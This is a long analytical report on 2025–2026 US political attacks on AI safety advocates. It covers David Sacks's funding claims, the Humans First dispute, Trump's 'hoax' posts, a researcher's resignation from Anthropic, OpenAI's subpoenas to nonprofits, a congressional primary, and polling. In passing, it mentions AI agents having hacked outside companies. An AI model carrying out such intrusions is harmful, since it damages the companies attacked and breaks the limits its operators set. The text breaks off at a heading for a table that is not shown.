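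The June posts were about motive. In early November 2025, Sacks added some evidence in an X post that blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Krishnan had written of an "AI safety industrial complex" the month before. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture. She had mapped hundreds of groups that want strict AI rules or a halt to advanced AI work, and traced more than $1 billion in funding to a few donors. They included Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Skype's Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the failed crypto exchange FTX and was later convicted of fraud. Moskovitz's organisation, Open Philanthropy, was "by far" the largest donor.

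Sacks also cited a poll in which 83 per cent of respondents in China thought the benefits of AI outweighed the harms, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. He attributed the difference to "propaganda money", but the two countries differ in far more than the spending of a few philanthropists. A better test would be whether American opinion of AI worsened as the money arrived, or whether people who had seen the groups' material worried more than people who hadn't.

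Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses, while the donors worry about human extinction. If the donors had bought public opinion, more people would presumably share the donors' fears. Sacks had listed job losses among the network's themes in June, and he could answer that it campaigns on whatever works, but then almost any public worry about AI would confirm his theory.

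Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks and that much of its other funding went to scientific progress.

### The dispute over Humans First

On X in March 2026, Sacks shared an article by Jordan Schachtel, publisher of The Dossier, and called the campaign group Humans First a "censorship power play" by effective altruists who wanted to turn conservatives against the AI industry. Humans First called itself a "nonpartisan social movement" that would put the future of AI in the hands of everyday people. That month dozens of New Yorkers from left and right met under its name in a church hall. One of them was Joe Allen, an associate of Steve Bannon, and one of the organisers had made his name in the Sunrise Movement, a left-wing climate group.

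The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* makes the case against Humans First. ("Astroturf" is a campaign that organisers disguise as a popular movement.) The Dossier names the founders as Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, who incorporated the group in California without advertising their jobs at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophic risks from AI. Two months later they incorporated a companion lobbying organisation. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had given the center more than $12 million. According to The Dossier, staff of groups aligned with effective altruism filled the Humans First Instagram account, and the group's website did not mention the founders.

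If this is accurate, the complaint about disclosure is fair. People who join a movement of ordinary citizens would probably want to know that employees of an AI safety nonprofit started it.

The censorship charge is much weaker. The Dossier quotes no proposal from Humans First to restrict what an AI model may say. It mentions the group's support for state "AI Bill of Rights" laws, the same name DeSantis gave his own plan for Florida. It also discusses Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck, who signed a "Pro-Human AI Declaration" that came out of a conference of about 90 political and civic leaders in New Orleans. The Dossier concedes that their scepticism about AI might be genuine, and that the organisers "didn't build these views. They harvested them." By that account, the organisers found people who already agreed with them, which is ordinary political organising.

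One member of Humans First, a political conservative and effective altruist, was angry that Sacks had misrepresented the campaign. He wanted other effective altruists to fight back harder when senior officials smeared them. His conservatism counted slightly against the theory that altruists had infiltrated the right from outside. Another effective altruist replied that outsiders keep trying to assign the movement a political position, though its members include some who want to automate software engineering and others who want to pause that automation.

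In April the group stopped being nonpartisan and rebranded as "grassroots conservatives", led by Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who helped organise Trump's rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), she said that left and right worked too differently for the original idea to succeed. She denied taking any money from Moskovitz and said he had not given to the Center for AI Safety for several years. Both her statement and the $12 million could be true, since the figure is a total and The Dossier gives no dates. But she mostly addressed the group's present funding, while the complaint was about its origins. The Washington Examiner confirmed that the group grew out of a project at the center and reported early funding from Open Philanthropy.

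On 18 May more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before release. Several developers had already agreed to early government reviews, an arrangement Platformer described as "awfully similar" to Biden's. The group, which Sacks had accused of trying to block progress, wanted to make government review compulsory.

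### September 2026: the "hoax" posts and the memes

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked on the initial training of large models, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

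Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied on X that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling a superintelligent system. In *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post written five days after the resignation, paddo (2026) counted 169 million views for Coxon's thread and quoted Amodei as saying he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

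Within a week of the resignation, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had all called for slower development. Coxon was part of the reason, and another was that AI agents had recently hacked several outside companies.

Trump rejected a slowdown during a visit to Ireland on Sunday 13 September. On Monday he posted about AI seven times in almost ten hours on Truth Social, according to Reese (2026) in the hostile newsletter *Donald Trump's High IQ Hoax*. The Department of War posted on X.

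| Platform | Who posted | What the post said | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Social | Trump | Fear of AI "destroying Humanity" is a hoax, like the Russia investigation | Evidence and motive |
| Truth Social | Trump | No industry's leaders had ever asked for rules that could bankrupt them | Motive |
| Truth Social | Trump | AI's only necessary guardrail is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" | Boast, with no argument about risk |
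| Truth Social | Trump | "I am the Hoax Buster" | Ridicule |
| X | Department of War's technology office | "Americanism, not effective altruism" | Ridicule |

A hoax is a deliberate falsehood, so Trump was saying that the danger was unreal and that the people warning about it knew this. The comparison with the Russia investigation appeals to readers who already believe that experts have lied about Trump, but it is irrelevant to what an AI system can do.

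Trump's question about motive was better. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy" (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). That premise contradicts Sacks's claim that rules would protect the leading companies from competitors. If Trump is right about the effect of the rules, the companies were asking for something against their own interests, which is a reason to think they were sincere.

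In the same post, Trump also wrote that China's president, Xi Jinping, had "just announced" that China would do nothing to hold AI back, but gave no source. He wrote that Google wanted to build in Finland because American permits were too hard to get, but cited no statement from the company about permits. Stan noted that Google had just announced a €13 billion investment in four Finnish data centre sites.

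Trump repeated the charge by phone that day at the All-In Summit, a Los Angeles conference held by Sacks's podcast. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, took the call on stage and put the president on speakerphone. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, saw Trump as adding his own grievances to a theory his Silicon Valley allies already held. The week before, Sacks and his co-hosts had suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season and the growing threat from open-source AI. The podcast and the phone call were not posts, but Talking Points Memo's *Trump and His Advisor Describe Criticism of AI as a Shadowy Plot* treated the president and his adviser as telling much the same story.

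The X account in the table, @DoWCTO, belongs to the office of the department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael. Its slogan recalls Trump's 2016 convention speech, which promised "Americanism, not globalism". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Michael told Fox News the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026), published in Semafor, reports that the administration was casting effective altruists as "the enemy" and reproduces a post from @DoWCTO.

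Hegseth had already mentioned effective altruism in February, while announcing a ban on a company. The September slogan was not part of any such announcement. Michael's office was using a government account to mock a private movement, which officials may lawfully do as long as they do not threaten anyone. The slogan made no factual claim for the movement's supporters to answer, whereas they could have answered a claim about their funding with figures.

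Effective altruists are easy to caricature. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 70 per cent of them leaned left, nearly 69 per cent were men and the average age was 32. Some take the welfare of shrimp seriously. A Trump political adviser outside the government used this material in a memo that circulated in the White House that month. In *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, Curi and Caputo (2026), who obtained the memo, quote its claim that the movement puts "shrimp over families". The adviser listed abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds as further reasons for suspicion, but did not connect any of them directly to Amodei.

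The memo placed Amodei at the foundation of effective altruism. That is wrong, since two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, started the movement in 2009, and Amodei denies being a member. Effective altruists also have critics outside Trump's side. A Democratic donor who has invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and "dangerous".

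Trump also wanted an organisation to take up the argument against "doomers". Curi (2026), in *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"*, described officials and executives scrambling over a weekend to become the next AI czar. This led two weeks later to Clayton's Super Intelligence Force, whose members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

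### Whether someone orchestrated Coxon's resignation

Sacks suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", as Hallas (2026) reported on 16 September in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. The word could mean that someone put Coxon up to resigning, or only that other people helped him publicise his own decision.

Ben Goertzel, a veteran AI researcher who dislikes the safety movement, made the fullest case for coordination in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). In 2021, before he worked on large language models, Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly received money from two effective altruist funds. In 2022 he reportedly won a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Goertzel also pointed to 80,000 Hours,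 an effective altruist careers organisation that has long encouraged people to join leading AI companies and change them from within. Coxon told Time that he hoped to do public work like the AI Futures Project's, which publishes forecasts of rapid AI progress.

Goertzel admits that the scholarship figure is "online gossip", because individual recipients' records no longer seem to be public. The other details make it plausible that Coxon worried about AI before he joined the industry and was not simply a programmer frightened by his job. But he could still have resigned because of those fears, which Goertzel himself thought seemed "heartfelt".

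Coxon left two months before his equity vested, as Kanchwala (2026) noted in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Giving up shares in a company about to go public is good evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence about why he left when he did, because waiting for the shares would have meant staying past the November midterm elections.

More evidence of outside help appeared after Sacks spoke. On 25 September, Smith (2026) wrote in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*, on the conservative site RedState, that Coxon had denied having help and that new reporting had found a public relations firm was involved. If Coxon's denial was false, readers have good reason to trust him less about how his campaign was run. The firm's involvement would partly support what Sacks said if it planned the thread, but much less so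 if it only arranged interviews after tens of millions of people had read the thread.

Neither Goertzel's evidence nor the report about the firm shows that anyone else decided Coxon should resign. Anthropic is unlikely to have conspired with him, since Coxon was accusing it of irresponsibility while it prepared to sell shares to the public. Sacks could reply that frightening claims about a product also advertise its power, and that Amodei used the resignation to promote his own plan. That would show that Amodei took advantage of the resignation, which is more plausible than his having arranged it.

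### Who pays whom, and who works where

The funding network is real, though estimates of its size differ widely. Weiss-Blatt's figure of more than $1 billion covers efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI. The Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, estimated $5.9 billion over six years. That total also includes left-of-centre political causes, general grant-making and "dark money" (political spending whose donors stay hidden), so it overstates the budget of the AI safety lobby, although the Washington Examiner presented it as money for shaping the AI debate. The Bull Moose Project also found that the movement had hired half a dozen Republican-connected lobbyists and firms "to provide them cover". Most interests that want something from a Republican government hire Republicans, although this can make support look broader than it is.

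Some of the money went to AI developers. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, according to Scribner, and funded alignment research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Roytburg. Donors who only wanted to stop AI would probably not have funded one of its leading developers. But the grants do support the suspicion that the same people back some of the companies and many of the groups that want to regulate them.

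Moskovitz is the best example. Goertzel notes that he was an early investor in Anthropic. If he still has a stake, he could profit from rules that his grantees promote, and that possible conflict should be disclosed whenever they lobby. Anthropic also has family and staff ties to effective altruism. Its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister, is married to a former leader of a philanthropy dedicated to AI safety. Time found deep connections to the movement among the company's early staff and funders. Daniela Amodei said in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology", but the same is true of many people with close ties to the movement.

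Shared money has not produced a single line, however. Safety advocates were among the angriest critics of Anthropic's draft bill in October.

Sacks had linked the government to the same network in an X post on 1 March 2026, two days after Trump's ban on Anthropic, about the company's hires from the Biden administration. In the post, he endorsed a clip of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen describing meetings in Washington where, Andreessen said, officials had laid out a plan to keep AI in the hands of a few companies. The post had nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America.

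Sacks named nobody, so readers could not tell whether the people Anthropic hired had been in those meetings. Hiring someone who worked on a policy also does not show that the company wanted the policy or helped design it.

Sacks himself faced questions about money that same September. *Wall Street Journal Reports Officials Researched David Sacks* (Kaloi, 2026) described a report that Trump officials had privately looked into whether he could profit from blocking AI regulation. An inquiry does not show that he could, let alone that profit explains his views. His arguments about compute thresholds and approval queues should be judged on their merits, regardless of his investments, and so should the arguments of effective altruists.

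### What shared funding shows

Adelstein told Roytburg that a risk can't be dismissed just because rich people agree it is serious. He is right about the logic, because a model that can help someone build a biological weapon can do so whether Moskovitz or the government paid for the test that revealed it.

Funding should affect how people count opinions, though. If 100 groups sign a letter and 80 of them depend on the same donor, a senator learns less from their agreement than from 100 separate judgements, because the donor probably chose groups that already agreed and would be less likely to renew a grant to one that changed its mind. This is the best point in Sacks's argument, and Krishnan had made a version of it about AI forecasters. It is a reason to look for people outside the network, such as Bannon and Beck, who came to their worries through conservative politics and religion. Musk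 also fits the theory poorly, since he sided with Sacks against Anthropic's defenders in 2025 and still called for a slowdown in 2026.

A campaign is deceptive only if it says something false or hides a fact that would have mattered to its audience, so sharing a donor does not make it deceptive. The Weiss-Blatt map includes university laboratories, nonprofits and blogs that use similar language, and Adelstein objected that similar language does not show coordination. Even groups that do coordinate deceive nobody if they say who they are. The early Humans First comes closest to deception, if its founders did leave their employer out of the story. Coxon's denial would also be deceptive if he already had a firm working for him when he made it.

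## What the attacks did to the standing of safety advocates

Officials who mock a movement presumably want others in Washington to stop listening to it. Nobody can measure a reputation directly, but it has visible signs. Advocates with good standing get meetings with officials, and some get government jobs or contracts. Lawmakers of both parties sponsor the rules they ask for, donors give them money, and voters tend to agree with them. Between October 2025 and November 2026, safety advocates did poorly wherever the White House had control and rather well elsewhere. It is much less clear how much of this came from posts on X.

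### Access, jobs and contracts

Safety advocates had little access to the administration even before the attacks. Trump revoked Biden's order on safety testing on his first day, months before Sacks wrote about an "influence operation". No safety group got a seat when the White House named PCAST's first members in March 2026. From the start, Trump had chosen advisers who disagreed with the advocates, and those advisers would probably have kept them out even if they had never posted about them.

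Anthropic suffered the largest known losses of government business, after Trump and Hegseth announced their ban in February 2026. These losses are poor evidence of how the attacks affected safety advocates' standing, because Anthropic was a supplier that had refused contract terms, while most safety groups depend on donations.

Congress was more receptive, as the FRONTIER Act and Cruz's talks with Klobuchar showed, although neither effort produced a law before the November election.

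### Intimidation in October 2025

The best direct evidence of harm comes from the week when Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. In the TechCrunch article *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, Zeff (2025) reported that many of the nonprofit leaders he contacted would speak only anonymously, to spare their groups from retaliation. Public criticism is a large part of what these groups do, so a leader who is afraid to be quoted is already less effective. But Zeff named no group that had lost a meeting, a grant or a government post, and Sacks was not the only person they had reason to fear.

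The other was OpenAI, which had sent subpoenas, legal orders to hand over documents or testify, to the advocacy group Encode and six other nonprofits that had criticised it. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI for straying from its nonprofit mission, and Encode had filed a brief on his side. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote on X that several groups' opposition to the company's restructuring had raised questions about who funded them and whether they were coordinating.

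A sheriff served Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, with a subpoena at home. OpenAI wanted his messages about SB 53 to California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Calvin called the lawsuit a pretext for intimidating critics. Kwon replied that sheriffs routinely deliver subpoenas and that OpenAI was looking for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. His explanation fits the questions about Musk's money better than it fits the demand for messages about a state bill.

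Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called The Midas Project, received a nearly identical demand. He wrote that if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". He suspected the company might want to keep his group busy with paperwork while officials in California and Delaware decided whether to approve its restructuring. Even Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

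Unlike Sacks's post, a subpoena forces a small nonprofit to search its files and probably pay a lawyer, even if it has done nothing wrong. But Sacks and Kwon both suggested in the same week that hidden interests stood behind calls for regulation. A nonprofit leader could easily have concluded that the White House and one of the most powerful AI companies were both targeting people like them.

Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Zeff that OpenAI meant to silence its critics and deter other nonprofits. He thought Sacks, by contrast, was worried that the safety movement was growing.

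Calvin and Johnston both kept speaking out. A year later Calvin was among the harshest critics of Anthropic's draft bill, and Johnston signed a public statement against the company in November 2026. Their persistence is weak evidence of how more timid or poorer groups reacted, though, because a group that decides to stay quiet seldom makes the news.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

The case people most often cite as a backfire began in November 2025, when the super PAC Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future had more than $100 million from AI executives and investors who want light regulation. Bores, a New York state assemblyman, had co-written the RAISE Act, a bill setting safety requirements for frontier developers.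 He was running in a crowded Democratic primary to succeed Jerrold Nadler, a retiring congressman from Manhattan.

The super PAC's spokesman, Josh Vlasto, told Weigel that Bores was a tool of effective altruism, much as Sacks had portrayed the wider safety movement. Weigel thought the attack had failed. Bores had been far from leading the race, and he could now present himself as the man the industry feared most. Nguyen (2026), who covers technology politics for The Verge, wrote before the vote that Anthropic and OpenAI had "Streisand-effected" Bores, meaning that their fight over him had drawn attention to him when he had been obscure. She called him the "poster child for AI safety regulation" and thought he might be the winner of the companies' feud.

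Alex Bores's supporters also appear to have spent more than twice as much as his attackers. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, while Public First Action, a super PAC with ties to Anthropic, spent around $11 million supporting him, according to West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race*. *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* (2026) puts the total for both sides at $27 million, which implies that his supporters spent about $19 million.

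Bores lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June 2026. With 85 per cent of the vote counted, Lasher had 39 per cent and Bores had 35, according to Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Bores still finished ahead of a member of the Kennedy family and a well-known anti-Trump lawyer. Lasher had an advantage unrelated to AI, because Nadler had chosen him as his successor, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*.

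The attack probably made Bores better known. It is much harder to say whether it won him votes overall, because the $19 million was spent in the same race and would have raised anyone's profile. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) described his defeat as neither a simple victory for the industry's money nor a reason for future candidates to avoid AI safety. The district is heavily Democratic, so an attack funded partly by Trump-aligned investors is close to an endorsement there. A Republican whom Trump called a doomer could not expect the same benefit.

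The race shows that the fight attracted money to the advocates' side. By late June, "pro-safety" super PACs had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections, compared with $22 million from "pro-innovation" ones, according to Fortune (2026). If the different counts are comparable, about two-thirds of the pro-safety money went to a single candidate who lost. Fortune found that AI companies were getting very little for their spending across 35 elections. Money from donors close to Anthropic is also not good evidence that safety nonprofits had become more popular, since the company has its own reasons to spend it.

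### What voters told pollsters

Most Americans already wanted stricter AI rules before Trump called the danger a hoax in September 2026. In March, 74 per cent of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll said the government was doing too little to regulate AI (ABC News, *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues*, 2026). In July, *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency.

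Only one pollster's figures allow a direct comparison over time. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66 per cent wanted more regulation in early October, six points more than in December 2025. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but any slant in its method would probably affect both polls about equally.

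Three other polls from the weeks after Trump's posts give results by party. *Trump and AI* (2026) is an online survey of 1,007 likely voters that began the day after Trump's seven posts. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), gives the party figures from an October Reuters/Ipsos poll.

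| Source | When | Position | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research | December 2025 | Want more AI regulation | 60% | Not given | Not given |
| Quinnipiac, in ABC News | March 2026 | Government does too little to regulate AI | 74% | Not given | Not given |
| *Trump and AI* | 15–16 September 2026 | Put safety before innovation | 76% | 80% | 73% |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | 24–28 September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
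| Navigator Research | Early October 2026 | Want more AI regulation | 66% | 74% | 61% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in 商傳媒 | Early October 2026 | Want stricter government rules | Not given | 80% | 61% |

The questions differ, so only the two Navigator rows show a trend, and it is modest. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, chance alone could produce a change of about four points. Navigator's October release gives the December figure only for the whole country, so it can't show whether Republicans and Democrats moved in different directions.

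Voters' priorities changed more than their support for regulation, which rose six points. Navigator asked people to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share who included AI rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to only 11 per cent in August 2026, then to 16 per cent in September and 21 per cent in October. That put AI about level with crime and taxes but still far behind inflation, at 61 per cent. Politicians can safely ignore a popular opinion that doesn't affect how people vote, so AI's rise as a priority may have helped the advocates more than the added support for regulation.

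The polls also contain some good news for the administration. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), opinion of AI itself improved from 42 per cent favourable and 51 unfavourable in September to 46 and 45 in October. Trump's enthusiasm may have persuaded some people, although the change is also close to what chance could produce. Liking AI does not seem to stop people from wanting it regulated, since 57 per cent of those who told Navigator they love AI wanted more rules.

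The administration's argument about China also had considerable support, which makes it a greater threat to advocates of a slowdown than jokes about shrimp. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet respondents were split on whether to accept falling behind other countries to reduce that risk, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

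These polls all measure opinion about AI or its regulation, so they are only an indirect guide to what voters think of safety groups. Navigator came closest when it asked whom people would trust to regulate AI and let them choose three answers. Independent experts outside government and industry came first with 48 per cent, ahead of a new federal agency with 33 per cent and AI companies with 21 per cent. That is encouraging for safety advocates if voters consider them independent, but Sacks tried to persuade people that they are not by posting about who funds them.

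### Republicans who disagreed with Trump

Greene and DeSantis had opposed Trump on state AI laws in 2025. In the 2026 campaign, some Republicans also disagreed with him about how fast AI should be developed. Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate nominee in Michigan, called for a slowdown so that the government could catch up, and for a one-year halt to new data centres in the state. His Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, used Trump's statements against Rogers, saying that Rogers would put the president's wishes first. Rogers had not publicly responded when ABC News reported on this on 18 September.

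Trump's posts therefore created a problem for Rogers, a Republican who partly agreed with the advocates. He could repeat his call for a slowdown and offend the president, or keep quiet and leave El-Sayed to argue for one. Other Republicans supported AI regulation on issues peripheral to the dispute. Ken Paxton, the Senate candidate in Texas, campaigned on restricting AI chatbots' contact with children but had taken no position on the severe risks that concern most safety groups.

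Ordinary Republicans were lukewarm about Trump's AI policy. *Trump and AI* reports that 77 per cent of them approved of his work as president, but only 40 per cent approved of how he handled AI. Another 18 per cent disapproved, and 42 per cent weren't sure.

Democrats did not clearly benefit. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported a small Republican lead on the issue in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party. A popular idea can go a long time without becoming law if neither party thinks it will win votes.

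### Whether voters follow their leaders

Political scientists call a leader's public position a "cue" because voters who have no time to study an issue can use it as a shortcut. To test whether cues influence voters, researchers ask people about the same policy but tell a randomly chosen group that a particular leader supports it. Since the groups are otherwise alike, any sizeable difference in their answers is probably due to the cue.

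Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope published a well-known experiment of this kind in 2019, using Trump as the leader. Because he had taken both liberal and conservative positions on several issues, they could truthfully tell some people that he supported the liberal side and others that he supported the conservative one. Many Republicans followed him in either direction, particularly strong partisans and those who knew little about politics.

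*Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a study of opinion on immigration, summarises earlier research by Martin Gilens and Naomi Murakawa, who concluded that cues from leaders work best when an issue is complex, when people know or care little about it, and when the leader's view resembles their own. It also cites research from the COVID-19 pandemic that found cues from politicians were a major factor in distrust of scientific experts. That finding is probably the closest parallel to a president calling AI researchers' warnings a hoax.

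AI is complex, so Trump's posts could have persuaded Republicans. But public interest in AI was rising quickly, and most Republicans did not share his view to begin with. One or two days after his posts, 73 per cent of Republicans still put safety before innovation, and 18 per cent chose innovation. The posts did not convert Republicans in large numbers, but a smaller effect can't be ruled out because nobody knows how the same people would have answered the week before.

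Polls could easily miss a smaller effect. If the posts reduced support for AI rules by 10 points among Republicans, who are roughly a third of voters, and changed nobody else's mind, national support would fall by only about three points. Two ordinary polls can differ by more than that by chance.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that Republican local policymakers were already less supportive of AI regulation than Democratic ones in 2022 and 2023, before Sacks had a job in government. His posts therefore can't have created the gap between the parties, though they may have kept it from closing.

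### Anthropic and the advocates

Officials often treated Anthropic and the safety groups as one network, but relations between the company and the groups were getting worse. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (July 2026), Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute criticised Anthropic and its competitors for seeking military work. Five months earlier, Hegseth had accused Anthropic of being too unwilling to help the military.

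On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urges readers to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power". According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the center, whose staff had founded Humans First, argued that Anthropic warned about AI systems that improve themselves while advertising its work on them to investors, had dropped its promises to pause unilaterally, and had lobbied to weaken safety bills.

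The signatories included leaders of many prominent safety groups, such as the Future of Life Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, PauseAI and ControlAI. People who usually oppose these groups also signed, including Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said the signatories "disagree on almost everything". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that there were more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

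The statement's accusation that Anthropic "lobbied for self-serving regulation" sounds much like Sacks, but the center was complaining that Anthropic had weakened safety bills, while Sacks objected to its wanting rules at all. The wording was vague enough for both Verdon and PauseAI to sign the same sentence.

The statement makes it hard to describe the advocates as Anthropic's lobbyists, which could help them with lawmakers who distrust the company. In July, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described the company's strained relations with policymakers, developers and partners. Investors were less troubled, and the day after the statement appeared, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest public offering ever. An official who damages Anthropic's reputation therefore does not necessarily damage the advocates' reputation.

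### What else changed people's minds

Trump's September posts came in the same few weeks as Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, news that AI agents had hacked outside companies, and calls by the heads of the leading AI developers to slow development. Any of these could have made voters more worried about AI, and together they probably had a larger effect than the posts. Voters also seem to have concerns that have little to do with human extinction. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84 per cent thought AI threatened American workers, and 56 per cent wanted limits on building data centres.

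Advocates were also paying to reach people directly. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a popular creator drew 1.6 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Events that did not involve officials could also have hurt the movement. On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about existential risk from AI.

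It is also unclear whether the attacks increased support for regulation or growing support prompted the attacks. Officials have more reason to attack a movement that is gaining support, which is how Steinhauser explained Sacks's posts in October 2025. If he was right, attacks and rising support would appear together even if the attacks had no effect, or hurt the movement less than other events helped it.

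An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities fairly cheaply. Researchers could show Trump's "hoax" post to a random half of a large Republican sample, then ask everyone in the sample about AI rules and the people who campaign for them. They would need to ask again some weeks later, because a post can briefly change people's survey answers without changing how they vote. The experiment would still not measure the effect on the few hundred officials, donors and congressional aides whose opinions most affect an advocate's access, and who rarely answer surveys.

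## Whether officials' posts foretell policy

Companies, investors and campaigners read officials' posts partly as signals of what the government will do, and a wrong guess can be expensive. In February 2026, military contractors had to decide from Hegseth's post whether to keep using Claude, days before he signed anything.

### What makes a statement informative

A threat is informative if an official is much more likely to make it when the government is going to act than when it isn't. Suppose an official dislikes 1,000 companies, and the government will eventually punish 100 of them. He threatens 80 of those 100 and 360 of the other 900, so only 18 per cent of his 440 threats come true. A more restrained official threatens the same 80 companies but only 45 of the others, so 64 per cent of her threats come true. A company should take her threats much more seriously than his, even if the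 wording is identical.

The most obvious reason to believe an official's threat is that the official has the power to carry it out. Ge, Kurov and Wolfe (2018), in *Stock Market Reactions to Presidential Statements*, argue that investors may treat a president's tweet about a company as real news because he can affect the company through executive orders, government contracts and tariffs. Hegseth has similar power over military suppliers, but Sacks never had power over any company.

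A statement is also a better guide to policy if abandoning it would hurt the official. Political scientists call the support a leader loses by backing down from a public threat an "audience cost". A public deadline exposes an official to that loss because everyone can see whether the official acts in time, while an insult doesn't because there is nothing to carry out. An official may lose little support by dropping even a specific threat on X if followers enjoyed reading it and never check what happened.

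Agreement among officials matters because few policies depend on one person. A president can overrule a secretary, and one department can deal with a company that another has banned. If several officials with different interests announce the same plan, they have probably already settled their disagreements about it.

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that a speaker can make without direct penalty or commitment. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed mathematically that listeners can still learn from such statements if they and the speaker want fairly similar outcomes, and that they learn less as those wishes diverge. An official who is bargaining with a company wants to frighten it whether or not he intends to act, so the company should discount his threats. He has much less reason to mislead his political allies about what he wants. Sacks's posts were therefore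 a good guide to which laws he would oppose but not to what the government would do to Anthropic.

### Ten posts and what followed

The table compares ten well-known posts with what the government did in the three months after each one, or up to early December 2026 for the September posts.
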